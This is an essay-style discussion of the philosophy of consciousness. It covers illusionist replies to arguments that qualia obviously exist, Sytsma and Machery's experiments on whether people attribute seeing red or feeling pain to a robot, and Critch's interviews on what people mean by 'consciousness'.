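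The argument behind this confidence is simple. If you attend to the taste in your mouth while you suck a lemon and call it "this", you may be wrong about its nature, its causes or whether it is physical, but you can't be wrong that there is something for the word to name. Philip Goff, quoted by Shabasson, gives the reason: "when you feel it, you know how it feels."

The argument shows at most that "this" refers to something, not that the thing has a felt quality. Someone in a desert who points at a mirage and says "that lake" is pointing at light bent by hot air, but there is no lake. Similarly, an illusionist can agree that you are attending to something when you say "this", but hold that it is a brain state that only seems to have a felt quality.

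The believer will answer that lakes can seem to be there when they aren't, but feelings can't. Niikawa helpfully distinguishes two senses of "feel" in this reply. If the word has its ordinary sense, an illusionist can accept that anyone who seems to feel something does feel something. If the believer means a feeling that is by definition ineffable or non-physical, the illusionist disputes that seeming to have one guarantees having one. Anyone who thinks there is a third sense, stronger than the ordinary one but free of these extra claims, has to say what it is. Chalmers would point to his pure concepts, and an illusionist would doubt that people have them.

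Dennett makes a different complaint about the person who says "I know how it is with me right now". Chase couldn't use this knowledge to work out whether he was in Sanborn's position, and Dennett asks what the point is of claiming it if nothing follows from it. But it does follow that what Chase is tasting now is not how water tastes to him, and he can compare it with the next sip, though he can't conclude anything about last year or about Sanborn.

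Even if pointing inward guarantees each person a referent, it doesn't guarantee that two people have the same one. In the same way, every zib owner could be sure that there was a fruit in their own box, even if the boxes held different fruits. An argument that "this" can't be empty therefore doesn't show whether "the taste of lemon" means the same to two people.

The general word "qualia" is in a better position, but the two sides disagree about whether they use it for the same thing. If Nida-Rümelin is right, illusionists use "phenomenal consciousness" for the same thing as everyone else and have false beliefs about it. Anthis reports that Dennett and Strawson, in an exchange published in 2018 and 2019, both acknowledged using different definitions of consciousness. People can define a word differently and still use it for the same thing, as ancient and modern astronomers did with stars,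 so Nida-Rümelin and Anthis could both be right.

### Asking people who are not philosophers

Philosophers often say that everyone knows what phenomenal consciousness is from their own case. Sytsma and Machery pointed out that Ned Block calls the idea "the common-sense conception of subjective experience", and that nobody had adequately tested whether common sense contains it. Their robot study, reported in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009), was meant to test this. If the category is obvious, people without philosophical training should treat standard examples of it, such as seeing red and feeling pain, alike.

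Their participants read about either the robot, called Jimmy, or an ordinary undergraduate called Timmy, who behaved in the same way. Some were asked whether he saw red, and others whether he felt pain when he got an electric shock. They answered on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. After exclusions, 372 participants had philosophical training, meaning at least an undergraduate major, finished or in progress, and 231 did not. The table gives their average answers.

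| | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain | Student saw red | Student felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with philosophical training | 3.48 | 2.02 | 5.90 | 6.44 |
| People without it | 5.15 | 2.54 | 5.98 | 6.15 |

The two groups clearly disagreed only about whether the robot saw red.

Sytsma and Machery suggested that ordinary people group mental states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant, and so hesitate to attribute either kind to a robot. In a further study, people without philosophical training were fairly willing to say that the robot smelled isoamyl acetate (average rating 5.31), but were neutral about whether it smelled banana (4.11) or vomit (4.15). The chemical isoamyl acetate smells of bananas, so the difference presumably came from its unfamiliar name. In later experiments, whether a smell or an emotion was pleasant made no difference to people's willingness to attribute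 it to a simple robot.

Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, addressed the objection that the robot "sees" red only in the sense that an automatic door sees you coming. People may also think of redness as a quality of the object, in which case a robot might need only a camera to see it. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, found limits to what researchers can learn by asking people about robots. His experiments still suggested that ordinary people's idea of qualia differs from philosophers', mainly in that ordinary people think of qualia as physical.

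*The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* explains that the first aim of the original study was to cast doubt on the assumption that the philosophers' category is obvious to everyone. The study gives some reason for doubt, but it can't show that ordinary people's words fail to refer to what philosophers mean. The participants were judging a robot, and people can share a word and disagree about which things it applies to, as when one gold buyer mistakes fool's gold for gold and another doesn't. Nobody first showed the participants Schwitzgebel's lists or asked them to compare their own pains with their own experiences of red.

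Sytsma and Machery chose not to ask whether the robot "experienced" red, because in ordinary English an experience is usually a significant encounter, such as meeting a bear. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that many languages have no exact equivalent of the modern English "experience", but that every language has a word for "feel". If she is right, a definition like Stoljar's, which relies on how a person feels, should be easier to translate than one that relies on "experience".

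### Asking people what they mean

Rafael Harth, who wrote the LessWrong post about a person who insists that qualia obviously exist, thinks most people who discuss consciousness fall into two camps. One camp regards consciousness as a high-level process like any other, and thinks nothing more will need explaining once scientists have explained why people talk about it as they do. The other is convinced that experience itself exists in some fundamental way, and that explaining why people talk about it would leave the experience unexplained. Harth thinks each camp takes the other's words in its own sense, so they talk past each other at length.

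His account fits what happened between Dennett and Strawson. But he bases it on watching people argue, and it's hard to tell from an argument whether two people use a word differently or disagree about the thing it names. Someone in the first camp may have the same experiences in mind as the other camp and just expect them to have an ordinary explanation.

*Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* describes informal interviews that Andrew Critch held with dozens of people between 2008 and 2018, most of them academics he met in graduate school. He asked "Are you conscious?" and then "How can you tell?", and nearly everyone said that they could just tell. He then asked them to attend to whatever they had noticed and describe it. If they answered with words such as "awareness" or "experience", he pressed them to describe its structure instead, in enough detail that he could in principle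 check for it in another mind. Most conversations lasted one to three hours.

Critch took few notes and wrote up the results from memory. From roughly thirty conversations, he lists seventeen answers about what people mean by "consciousness", each given by at most about three people. They include introspection, pleasure and pain, a sense of purpose, being awake, sensing where one's limbs are, and the feeling of being located behind one's eyes. He thinks people use the word for whatever inner process they notice and value for its own sake, and that this is why they agree that it matters but not on what it is.

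The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* likewise suggests that the word can refer to many distinctions at once, depending on the speaker, and that more precise words might replace it.

Critch's method may have produced much of the striking variety in his list. When he ruled out "awareness" and "experience" and asked for structure, he was asking for a theory. People in 1700, asked to describe the structure of water without saying that it was wet or came from rivers, would have given many incompatible answers, all of them about water. One reader was surprised that nobody had mentioned what it is like to experience the world, and wondered whether Critch had turned such answers into something more concrete. But somebody who defines consciousness as the sense of where their limbs are is using the word for something narrower than their neighbour is.

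After most of the interviews, Critch told people what others had said, and more than 80% of them seemed surprised. So they had assumed that everyone else meant what they meant, like the people who answered Galton's questions about the breakfast table. Critch doesn't report what they did next. If they took back their own answers, as Burge's patient did when his doctor told him about arthritis, they had probably been trying to use a common word all along and had wrongly described what it refers to. If they insisted that they had been talking about something different from the others, they had been using the word in a sense of their own.
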